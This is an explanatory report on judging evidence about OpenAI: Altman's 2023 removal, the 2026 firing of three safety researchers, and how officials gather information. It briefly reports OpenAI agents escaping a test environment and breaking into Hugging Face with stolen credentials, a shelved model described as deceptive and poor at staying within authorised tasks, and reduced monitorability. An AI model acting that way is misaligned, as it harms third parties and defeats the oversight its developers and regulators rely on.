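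The public could see none of this at the time. Murati publicly called for Altman's return, and her name came first on the employees' letter, which also complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive. In March 2024, The New York Times reported her part in Altman's removal. At the trial, Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

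Toner and Murati have explained this change of sides differently. Toner called Murati "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, when "she didn't realize that she was the wind". *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Murati said in June 2026 that she had acted quickly because OpenAI would otherwise probably have fallen apart. Toner has an interest in blaming someone else for the board's defeat. Murati now runs her own AI company and benefits from being seen as steady in a crisis.

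Both women may be partly right. Somebody can believe both that a chief executive is deceptive and that removing him this way will destroy the company. Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process, according to Robertson and Lopatto. Sutskever told the court that he signed the employees' letter because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune reported.

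At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati for a hint of how things were going. She replied, "Sam this is very bad", warning him that the board would not take him back. Quoted alone, that text could be read as a judgement on his behaviour. She added that the directors had explained to her "why you can't be ceo". In the messages that Field quotes, she did not tell him that some of their reasons had come from her.

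### The resignation that did not happen on Saturday

The Verge reported on the evening of Saturday 18 November that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had since wavered. Its source was "close to Altman", so they had reason to make the directors look beaten. A reader who used the same guesses as in the hypothetical board resignation example would have put the probability of an agreement at about 0.24 to 0.31.

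The texts suggest that Altman's side may have believed the story. On Sunday evening or early Monday, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a "configuration". Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it would not work. When Murati said the board was determined to keep him out, Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". So there had been serious talks, and Altman, at least, thought the directors wanted him.

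In a public statement on Sunday, however, the directors stood firmly by their decision and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Early on Monday morning, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott replied, "For real this time?" He had evidently heard a similar claim before that turned out to be wrong, though his message doesn't mention the Saturday report. An agreement was still two days away, and D'Angelo never left the board.

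All these messages came from Altman, Murati and Microsoft. The directors may have accepted an offer and then withdrawn, or Altman's side may have mistaken D'Angelo's attempts at a compromise for the consent of the whole board. Messages among the directors, or a dated draft agreement, would be much better evidence.

### The talks with Anthropic

Reuters reported that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he had declined. Its two sources had been "briefed on the matter", so their accounts were secondhand.

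Sutskever, who took part in the talks, testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then had a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. According to Sutskever, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

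The secondhand sources were therefore right about the talks. They may have been wrong about who started them, because Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Knowing who made the first contact would show whether the board was looking for someone to rescue the company or a competitor saw an opportunity. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone at Anthropic had reached out to a director that month, Sutskever said he had heard only speculation.

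### A quiet board and a talkative opposition

The directors planned the dismissal in secret because, Toner later explained, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. They stayed quiet once he knew. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Toner did not comment when a journalist emailed her that weekend. Neither the announcement on Friday nor the statement on Sunday gave an example of what Altman had done.

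It now seems that the board may have stayed silent partly to protect a source, although many people took its silence as a sign that it had no case. Much of the written evidence had come from Murati, who was first the board's interim chief executive and then a leader of the campaign against it. Publishing her screenshots would probably have exposed her as their source, and she showed no wish to come forward. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. The directors could still have described incidents they knew about themselves, such as learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so Murati's reluctance doesn't explain all of their silence.

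Altman had more freedom to talk and more people to talk for him. His advisers included Chris Lehane, the political consultant who now runs OpenAI's public affairs. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, relayed criticism of the board to Swisher. Her followers could see the criticism but couldn't tell that it had come through Chesky.

Swisher called the board "incompetent" on CNN and argued that it should resign, according to Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*. She also dismissed reports that Altman was manipulative and headstrong, saying they described a typical Silicon Valley chief executive. Marcus quotes a post in which she called the directors "a clod of a board". He has a quarrel with Swisher, who blocked him on X, but the post he quotes was public.

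Kara Swisher has been fairly open about her relationship with Altman. She wrote in her memoir that she had known and liked him since 2005. In March 2024 he interviewed her on stage about the book, at an event announced by City Arts & Lectures (2024). They discussed her live coverage of his dismissal, and she released the conversation as an episode of On with Kara Swisher, *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book*. Two years later, Newcomer's *Kara Swisher* (2026) still discussed whether she had been too close to him.

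People around Altman were well placed to know which director had turned against him and what he was planning next, and Swisher was quick and often accurate on these points. But they were in a poor position to know why the directors had stopped trusting him, and they had a strong incentive to make the board's reasons sound trivial. A reader could have relied on Swisher for news of who opposed Altman and what he planned to do, and looked elsewhere for the board's motives.

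Microsoft was also guessing. At 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, who ran Microsoft's communications, with a timeline and "our best understanding of what was going on". Scott began by describing Sutskever as increasingly at odds with Altman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) printed the email under a heading that presented it as an explanation of why the board "really" fired Altman, but Scott did not claim to know that. Shaw may have used the email to brief reporters, but the email doesn't show that he did.

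Some of what happened that month stayed private until it came out in court. Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed by text who should sit on OpenAI's new board. Scott opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, with a "strong, strong no". The court first released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out, and GeekWire reported that many of them became public only when Nadella testified in May 2026. Even a reader who had perfectly checked every article from November 2023 would not have known which candidates Microsoft opposed.

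### How secondhand claims misled insiders

Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a director, but he relied on secondhand information too. He wrote in his memo that Altman had lost his earlier job as head of Y Combinator, a startup investor, for similar behaviour. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had told him that as well, and he had not asked Brockman.

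The memo accused Altman of misrepresenting what Jason Kwon, then an OpenAI lawyer, thought about safety review for the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the company's safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not contacted several people named in the memo, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati.

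He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to speak to certain employees, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

If nearly all of the 52 pages of screenshots came from Murati, a director who also spoke to her and heard the same complaints had not found a second source. The screenshots could still corroborate each other if they included Altman's own messages, because Murati could choose which of those to share but not what he had written. Her descriptions of what other people thought were much weaker evidence.

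The directors had other evidence. Toner had found the discrepancy over the GPT-4 approvals. Sutskever knew firsthand that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. So the discovery that Sutskever relied heavily on Murati weakens parts of the memo but doesn't refute the board's case.

Sutskever did not withdraw the accusations either. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he still considered secondhand knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

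Murati later provided some of the firsthand evidence he had lacked. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This appears to be the same episode. Murati is a direct witness to what Altman told her, but only Kwon, or a message he wrote at the time, could provide equally direct evidence of what the lawyers had decided.

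### Checking the sworn record

Witnesses under oath also have interests. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His lawyer told him not to reveal how much the stake was worth. These ties make his accusations against Altman more credible, because the accusations could damage a company he profits from. The same ties call for more caution about testimony that OpenAI's lawyers wanted to hear, such as his statement that the board was inexperienced.

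Toner has called part of his testimony false. Claims about her that rest on his memory alone, such as that she was enthusiastic about a merger with Anthropic, therefore need more support than claims on which the two agree. He was also recalling events from two years earlier, and he often said he did not remember.

The published excerpts skip from page 169 to page 300, and the first part breaks off just after one of Musk's lawyers asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman.

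Press reports quoted in testimony can also look like evidence. In McCauley's deposition, lawyers asked her about a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, and parts of the transcript quote it word for word. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers excluded those parts from the trial in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The article was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, and reading it aloud under oath did not change that. She did, however, allow questions about an article that McCauley and Toner wrote. Her ruling was about what the jury could hear, and an inadmissible article may still be accurate.

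Sutskever's deposition makes a rare check possible, because it compares the same Wall Street Journal article with the testimony of one of its subjects. He confirmed the article's claim that he had been waiting until the board's composition would allow Altman's removal. The article also said that he had expected employees to cheer, but he testified that he had not expected them to cheer or to feel strongly either way. He had never spoken to the reporter, Keach Hagey, about the article, so readers who took its description of his thoughts as a sign that he had would have been wrong. Her sources had described his plan accurately but exaggerated the reaction he expected from employees.

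Reports about testimony also contain mistakes. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati said that Altman was "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government reported that she said this about Musk. The first version is much more likely, because Robertson and Lopatto's courtroom notes record her saying that Altman set executives against each other, and her 2022 document had already linked his management to "chaos and churn". The lawyers played her recorded testimony on 6 May. The court was offering live audio by then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), so anyone listening could have heard which man she meant. The official transcript is the best way for everyone else to settle the question.

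Even the length of Sutskever's memo varies between accounts. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer called it a 52-page memo and Sutskever agreed. The New Yorker reported about 70 pages, which GenAI Academy's *The New Yorker just dropped a bomb on Sam Altman* describes as Slack messages and personnel documents from which Sutskever compiled more than one memo. The larger number may include the memo about Brockman or material that Sutskever left out. The difference hardly affects the accusations, but anyone who cites a page count should say which document it refers to.

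OpenAI's own inquiry is harder to assess because WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted it, released no written report. The new board hired the firm to investigate Altman's dismissal when he returned. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said that the old board had acted because of a loss of trust and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Musk asked the court to exclude evidence of the inquiry, partly because he thought OpenAI was disclosing confidential legal material selectively. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She barred the defence from telling jurors that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation, because testing that description would have required a trial within the trial. She did not rule on whether the inquiry was independent.

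Sutskever said that WilmerHale's investigators had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the inquiry. He felt too far removed to judge the inquiry itself. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her greatest worry about the aftermath was that OpenAI had not told the public what really happened. Zilis has had a romantic relationship with Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but anyone can see for themselves how little OpenAI published. The finding of a loss of trust in OpenAI's summary of the inquiry matches the later testimony. The summary's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is based on interviews and documents that outsiders cannot examine.

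## Working on an unresolved case: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public in October 2026. There is no sworn record of it like the one for the events of November 2023, so an official who has to explain it must rely on newspaper articles, an open letter, posts on X and OpenAI's statements.

### The sequence of events

The dispute followed a security failure. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an AP article. Forlini reported that two of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak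 and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was its technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information reports security concerns about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design made its reasoning harder to monitor | The Information; the three researchers deny being its sources |
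| 9–12 September | Wang and Korbak publicly criticise the pace of AI development and OpenAI's conduct | Their own posts |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators access like that of employees | His own post |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra | The Journal, with confirmation from OpenAI's safety chief |
| 1 October | The Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation | An OpenAI spokesperson, for the dismissals and the policy violations |
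| By 3 October | The Journal adds the three names | Unnamed people "with knowledge of the matter" |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies | The researchers, by name |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals | A public statement on X |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four outside assessors, including METR | OpenAI |

The story about the shelved model was the easiest to check. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters also relayed the Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A named executive had therefore confirmed the main reason for shelving the model, but outsiders would need the test results to judge how badly it had behaved.

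No public evidence connects the three researchers with that story. TechCrunch's article on the dismissals mentioned the model, along with a New York Times report from two days earlier that OpenAI executives had "brushed aside employees' warnings". Both are fair background, but in an article about dismissed safety researchers they may lead readers to assume that OpenAI dismissed the three for giving such warnings, which neither report establishes.

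The September article about Astra also has some support from outside the press. In a published letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether technical changes to Astra would affect the company's oversight of its agents, and stated that OpenAI had acknowledged the model would be less monitorable. If OpenAI did acknowledge this, the concern doesn't depend on who talked to The Information, or why. The letter can't count as a second source for the rest of the article, though, because the senator's staff may have read the article before they wrote their questions.

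### One Journal story, eight other outlets

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) is a useful guide to the early coverage because it records where each outlet got its information. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their articles on the Journal's. Gizmodo, the Washington Examiner and The Independent credited the Journal for the names. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) makes clear that SiliconANGLE also relied on the Journal for the allegation about an outside organisation. At least eight outlets therefore drew on a single original report.

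Some of them did add something. Gizmodo and The Independent both quoted a September post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Gizmodo dated it 12 September and The Independent 11 September, which suggests that each had looked up the post, perhaps in different time zones. CBS News obtained a new statement, but it came from OpenAI, which had already given the Journal its account. OpenAI said that its safety teams had access to information requiring deep trust and that the investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

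Outlets described the outside organisation differently as the story spread. Most called it a third-party AI safety organisation, but the Washington Examiner's headline called it an "AI safety advocacy group" and The Independent's called it an "AI safety firm". The difference matters because passing secrets to campaigners sounds much worse than telling a contractor too much. No outlet that Bot Mutiny reviewed had named the organisation. The web address of Quartz's article contains the words "leaked confidential data", without "allegedly".

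OpenAI's quoted statements from 1 October don't mention an outside organisation. The spokesperson said the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". A reader who knew only the Journal's summary would probably have overlooked the word "accessing", because the story seemed to be about sharing. The word made more sense a week later, when Wang said OpenAI had accused her of looking at an executive's email.

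The Journal's unnamed sources had the names right, as the three confirmed when they published their letter. TechCrunch had told its readers that it had not confirmed the identities, a sensible precaution because naming the wrong person as a leaker could damage a career. But correct names are little evidence that the accusation was true, since many people at OpenAI could know who had stopped coming to work without knowing what the investigation had found.

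Critics of the company also went further than the evidence. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, when nobody outside the company had yet heard from the researchers or learned what information was involved. Shaunna Thomas, of the political group Guardrails Alliance, blamed Altman personally, but none of the news reports Bot Mutiny reviewed said that he had made or approved the decision.

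### What the two sides have said

The researchers' accounts differ from one another, because OpenAI seems to have given them different reasons.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the reason, given only verbally, was "the way I communicated with METR". He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the three added that he believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms.

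Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She said she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes". Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) relays these details from TechCrunch.

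Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, OpenAI board members and executives supported this work, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. That is his inference about OpenAI's motive, whereas Korbak and Wang described what the company had told them.

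All three also denied leaking to The Information. OpenAI does not accuse them of this in any of its quoted statements, and the letter responds to "various versions of events circulating" among employees, so they may have been answering a rumour. Their denial could be true without answering OpenAI's actual complaint.

OpenAI has given less detail. On 9 October, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. The company said the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas. It also described a breach of trust beyond what they had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*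 (2026), an AFP article.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of the complaint. But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. It has not said what information the three mishandled or which policies they violated, and it gave TechCrunch no direct answer when asked about the policies. Korbak's account may be accurate but incomplete, or OpenAI may have told him one thing and reporters another.

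The two sides disagree less about what happened than the headlines suggest. Korbak agrees that he communicated closely with METR, Balesni that he shared materials, and Wang that she opened a sensitive email. The two sides dispute whether OpenAI had authorised these actions and whether they were serious enough to justify dismissal. OpenAI refers to "established company procedures", while the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If the letter is right, that helps Korbak's case most, but it has little bearing on the rules for reading an executive's email.

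The AFP headline, that the researchers say they lost their jobs over safety warnings, fits Balesni's post better than it fits the other two accounts. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) was more precise, reporting their allegation that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

### What "leak" can mean

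OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers for alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed the report, which described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Since Sutskever had tried to remove Altman five months earlier, a reader could easily have imagined that a faction was leaking secrets to the press.

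Aschenbrenner later gave a different account, saying that OpenAI had dismissed him after he shared a safety document with outside researchers, as Riley noted. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, Aschenbrenner also said that he had refused to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign, and that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity. Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

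The accusation also gained details. Riley's article links to an April 2024 TechStartups story whose web address includes the claim that the leaks were about Q*, the project in the disputed Reuters story. Telling a reporter about a secret breakthrough is very different from asking researchers elsewhere to read a safety document. Aschenbrenner's account, even if accurate, doesn't establish what Izmailov did.

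In both years, people used "leak" or "sharing confidential information" for acts with little in common.

| Act | Example | What the accused person says |
|---|---|---|
| Giving confidential information to a reporter | The rumour that the three were behind The Information's article on Astra | All three deny it |
| Telling an outside evaluator more than the company allows | OpenAI's complaint against Korbak, by his account | Talking to METR was his job |
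| Sending an internal document to outside researchers | Aschenbrenner, by his own account | He shared a safety document |
| Opening an email without a reason to | OpenAI's complaint against Wang, by her account | She did it by mistake and reported it at once |

Only the first of these is a leak to the press, and the last involves no disclosure outside the company. All four might break a company's rules, and giving secrets to an evaluator can do real harm if the evaluator's security is poor. But an official who reads that a lab has dismissed "leakers" should find out what they disclosed and to whom before judging them.

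The word "whistleblower" can mislead in the same way. None of the three has described the contact with METR as a report of wrongdoing, and Korbak says in his defence that he was doing routine work OpenAI had assigned him.

### Three explanations

The three may have committed a breach serious enough that OpenAI would have dismissed any employee for it. OpenAI may have used the rules as a pretext to retaliate against people who had become inconvenient. Or it may have dismissed them for a real breach that it would have tolerated from a less troublesome employee. The explanation may also differ for each person, which is easy to forget because they wrote one letter and OpenAI answered them together.

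Much of the evidence fits all three explanations about equally well, so it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Whichever is true, OpenAI would deny retaliation and the researchers would probably deny serious wrongdoing. A guard may escort out an employee accused of mishandling secrets whether or not the accusation is fair. Lawyers might prefer to give the reason for a dismissal orally rather than in writing, whether the employer's case is strong or weak.

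The timing is also consistent with both explanations. The dismissals came after weeks of embarrassing news about OpenAI's agents, when executives might have been quick to punish critics. During those weeks, the safety team was also handling unusually sensitive material and talking to outsiders about it, which made a real breach more likely.

CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow down. That would be good evidence of retaliation if few of their colleagues had done the same, but weak evidence if dozens had and kept their jobs. Korbak had written that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" how unhappy he was, so he evidently believed at the time that OpenAI tolerated criticism. This counts a little against the idea that OpenAI dismissed him for speaking publicly, but it doesn't bear on whether managers resented his work with METR.

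OpenAI's choice of what to discuss counts somewhat against it. The company has repeatedly denied one motive and alleged a larger breach than the researchers admit, but it has not named any policy it says they violated. Naming one would reveal no secrets, though OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not doing so.

The detail in Wang's account makes it somewhat more credible. She described a request to the IT department and a message to an executive, and lying about either would have been risky because OpenAI could check both. She also admitted opening the email, which didn't help her. The company's reply that there was more to the story may still be true, since she had a strong reason to leave out anything worse.

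One investigation led to the dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers for what seem to be unrelated acts, which is odd. OpenAI may have searched the records of people who knew about Astra to find The Information's source, and found other violations along the way. This is speculation, because OpenAI has not said publicly what started the investigation. If it is right, the researchers could have broken the rules and still been treated unfairly, because a search of any other team might have found just as many violations.

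The earlier dismissals could mean that OpenAI enforces its rules on outside contacts consistently, or that it uses those rules against safety researchers in particular. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what happened to product managers or engineers who shared similar documents.

The researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR among the four organisations chosen in November, so the work did not end. But the access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.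 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but agreed that it fell short of the promise.

None of this shows why OpenAI dismissed the three. OpenAI might keep working with METR whether it had punished a real breach or had retaliated and needed to reassure the public. It also isn't certain that METR was the organisation in the Journal's story, because NPR reported that Korbak was the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

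The least likely explanation is that OpenAI invented the accusations and the three did nothing that any rule could cover, since each of them describes doing something that a strict policy on sensitive information might forbid. The public evidence doesn't show whether they committed a serious breach, committed a minor one that OpenAI punished selectively, or had permission for what they did and were dismissed in retaliation. A cautious briefing in December 2026 could say that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation into how they handled information, that they dispute that they broke its rules, and that no independent review of the evidence has become public.

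### What would settle it

A few internal records would do more to separate the explanations than any number of further statements.

| Record | Would suggest a real breach | Would suggest retaliation | Would suggest selective punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules in force at the time | They plainly forbade the conduct | They allowed it | They forbade it, but staff routinely ignored them |
| Cases of other employees who did the same | OpenAI dismissed them too | OpenAI had treated the conduct as acceptable | OpenAI warned them and let them stay |
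| The order that started the investigation | A security alert or complaint came first | An executive asked for it after public criticism | An alert came first, but investigators looked only at critics |
| Korbak's messages to METR | They contain material his managers had told him to withhold | They contain only what his managers had approved | They contain unapproved material of a kind his colleagues also shared |
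| Logs of the executive's email account | Wang opened many messages | She opened one by mistake, as she says | She opened several, and others with leftover access did too |

OpenAI holds nearly all of these. The researchers may have kept some of their own messages, but publishing them could break the confidentiality rules that OpenAI already accuses them of violating. METR knows what Korbak told it and could say whether he went beyond the agreed terms, but it now depends on OpenAI for access and may prefer to stay out of the dispute. The new assessors are examining models and monitoring systems, not personnel decisions.

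A lawsuit could force the documents out, though the sworn record of the events of November 2023 took more than two years to appear, and a settlement could keep this one private. Wang's claim that she asked the IT department to remove her access before she opened the email would be much quicker to check. Such requests normally carry a date, and OpenAI could confirm or deny this one without revealing what the email contained. If the request exists, it would be hard to argue that she was trying to keep the access secret, but it wouldn't show what OpenAI's complaint about Korbak was or whether Wang had read anything else.

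## What officials can do besides read the press

Officials can ask a lab for information, and some can compel it to answer. But they usually start from the same news articles as everyone else, and an official who repeats an article can make it look better supported than it is.

### News reports in official letters

On 22 July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators (2024) sent Sam Altman 12 questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They were responding to "recent reports", which they identified in a footnote as two articles from the New York Times, two from the Washington Post and one from Vox. This is a sensible use of the press, because a question can be worth asking even if the article behind it is wrong.

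Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI nine days later. He gave the senators some new facts, including that the company had opened an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024. NDTV reported that he also promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

Some of Kwon's answers addressed slightly different questions from the ones the senators had asked. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. Kwon replied that the promise covered 20 percent of the resources the company "had secured" by July 2023, spread over several years and across all its safety work. That could be far less than a fifth of what OpenAI had a year later. NDTV's summary left out this qualification. The senators also asked whether OpenAI might stop former employees from selling their equity.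 Kwon answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but an employee can keep shares and still be unable to sell them.

On 8 August, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) used Kwon's reply to ask more precise questions, such as how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. But they also stated as fact that the board had removed Altman partly over "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". They took those words from the Reuters article about Q*, which had relied on unnamed sources for the board's grievances. Readers who skipped the footnote citing the article could have thought that the two members of Congress had established the board's motive themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner later gave other reasons under oath.

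The footnotes can also mislead by their number. At least eight of them cite the same New York Times article.

### The aluminium tubes

The best-known case of officials citing the press to support their own claims took place largely on Sunday 8 September 2002, in the months before the Iraq war.

1. Unnamed officials in the Bush administration told Michael Gordon and Judith Miller of the New York Times that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the officials believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.
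2. The Times published the story on its front page that Sunday.
3. The same morning, Vice-President Dick Cheney cited the Times on NBC's *Meet the Press*. He said he didn't want to discuss intelligence sources, but that it was "now public" that Iraq had been seeking such tubes.
4. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, discussed the tubes on CNN and warned of a mushroom cloud, an image the article had attributed to unnamed officials.
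5. Viewers had now heard the claim from a newspaper and from two of the most senior people in the government, although all of it went back to the administration's own intelligence.

Cheney learned little from the article, since he could read the intelligence himself. To his audience, though, the article looked like independent confirmation. It also let him discuss a secret subject without appearing to disclose anything.

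Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. The Times reported some of this disagreement five days later, deep in another article. The postwar search for Iraqi weapons also found that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. When the Times reviewed its coverage in May 2004, its editors wrote that the story had come from the best American intelligence sources available at the time, but that the paper should have presented it more cautiously. The story's first hints of doubt came 1,700 words into a 3,600-word article.

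Gordon later disputed that the White House had handed the reporters the story, and he may well be right. Either way, the loop only requires an official to treat a newspaper's account of the government's view as independent support for that view.

The same thing could happen with an AI lab, most easily when the government is in a dispute with the company. During the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, officials were briefing reporters anonymously while the department was preparing a case against the company. If one official had told a newspaper that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and a colleague had then cited the article in an official memo, the government would have been citing its own claim, as it did in 2002. No such citation has come to light. Warren and Trahan's letter was a simpler mistake, because they had not been Reuters' sources.

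Officials can prevent this by asking, before they cite an article, whether anyone in their own government was a source for it. They can also keep the attribution when they brief others, such as "one newspaper, citing two unnamed officials", so that a minister doesn't count the same officials twice.

### Seven ways to get information

| Channel | Speed | Legal force | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
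|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Weeks | No power to compel an answer | The company's position, under its own name | Answering a different question |
| Hearing | Weeks to months | Strong only if the committee issues a subpoena | Firsthand accounts, open to follow-up questions | Choosing friendly witnesses |
| Subpoena | Weeks to months | A court can enforce it | Internal documents and testimony | Fighting over scope; choosing targets for political reasons |
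| Protected disclosure by staff | Whenever an insider decides to speak | Protects the speaker but compels nobody | Problems the company has not admitted | Defining protected people or subjects narrowly |
| Mandatory incident report | 24 hours to 15 days in California | Fines | The company's account of certain events | Deciding that an event falls below the threshold |
| Outside audit | Weeks to months | Often only a contract | The state of models, logs and safeguards | Limiting the period, the data or the auditor's independence |
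| Court discovery | Often years | A court can punish refusal | Private messages and sworn testimony | Settling the case or keeping documents sealed |

A written question is often the only one of these tools a legislator can use alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of the U.S. House led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to a conference talk, a blog post and several technical reports. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient, listed what it left out and set a new deadline. An individual member of Congress can't issue a subpoena, so OpenAI could legally ignore the deadline.

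Casar's list was still useful. Reuters had reported that someone disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states quoted this as one of several "red flags" that should have warned OpenAI. A month later, Casar noted that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied it. The attorneys general had used the unconfirmed report as part of an accusation. Casar asked about it instead, which was safer given the evidence then available.

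Officials can ask follow-up questions more easily in hearings than in letters. In September 2024, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. His testimony is firsthand evidence of why he left, but weaker evidence that his former colleagues were irresponsible. To test that claim, the senators would have needed documents or other witnesses.

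### The 2026 subpoenas

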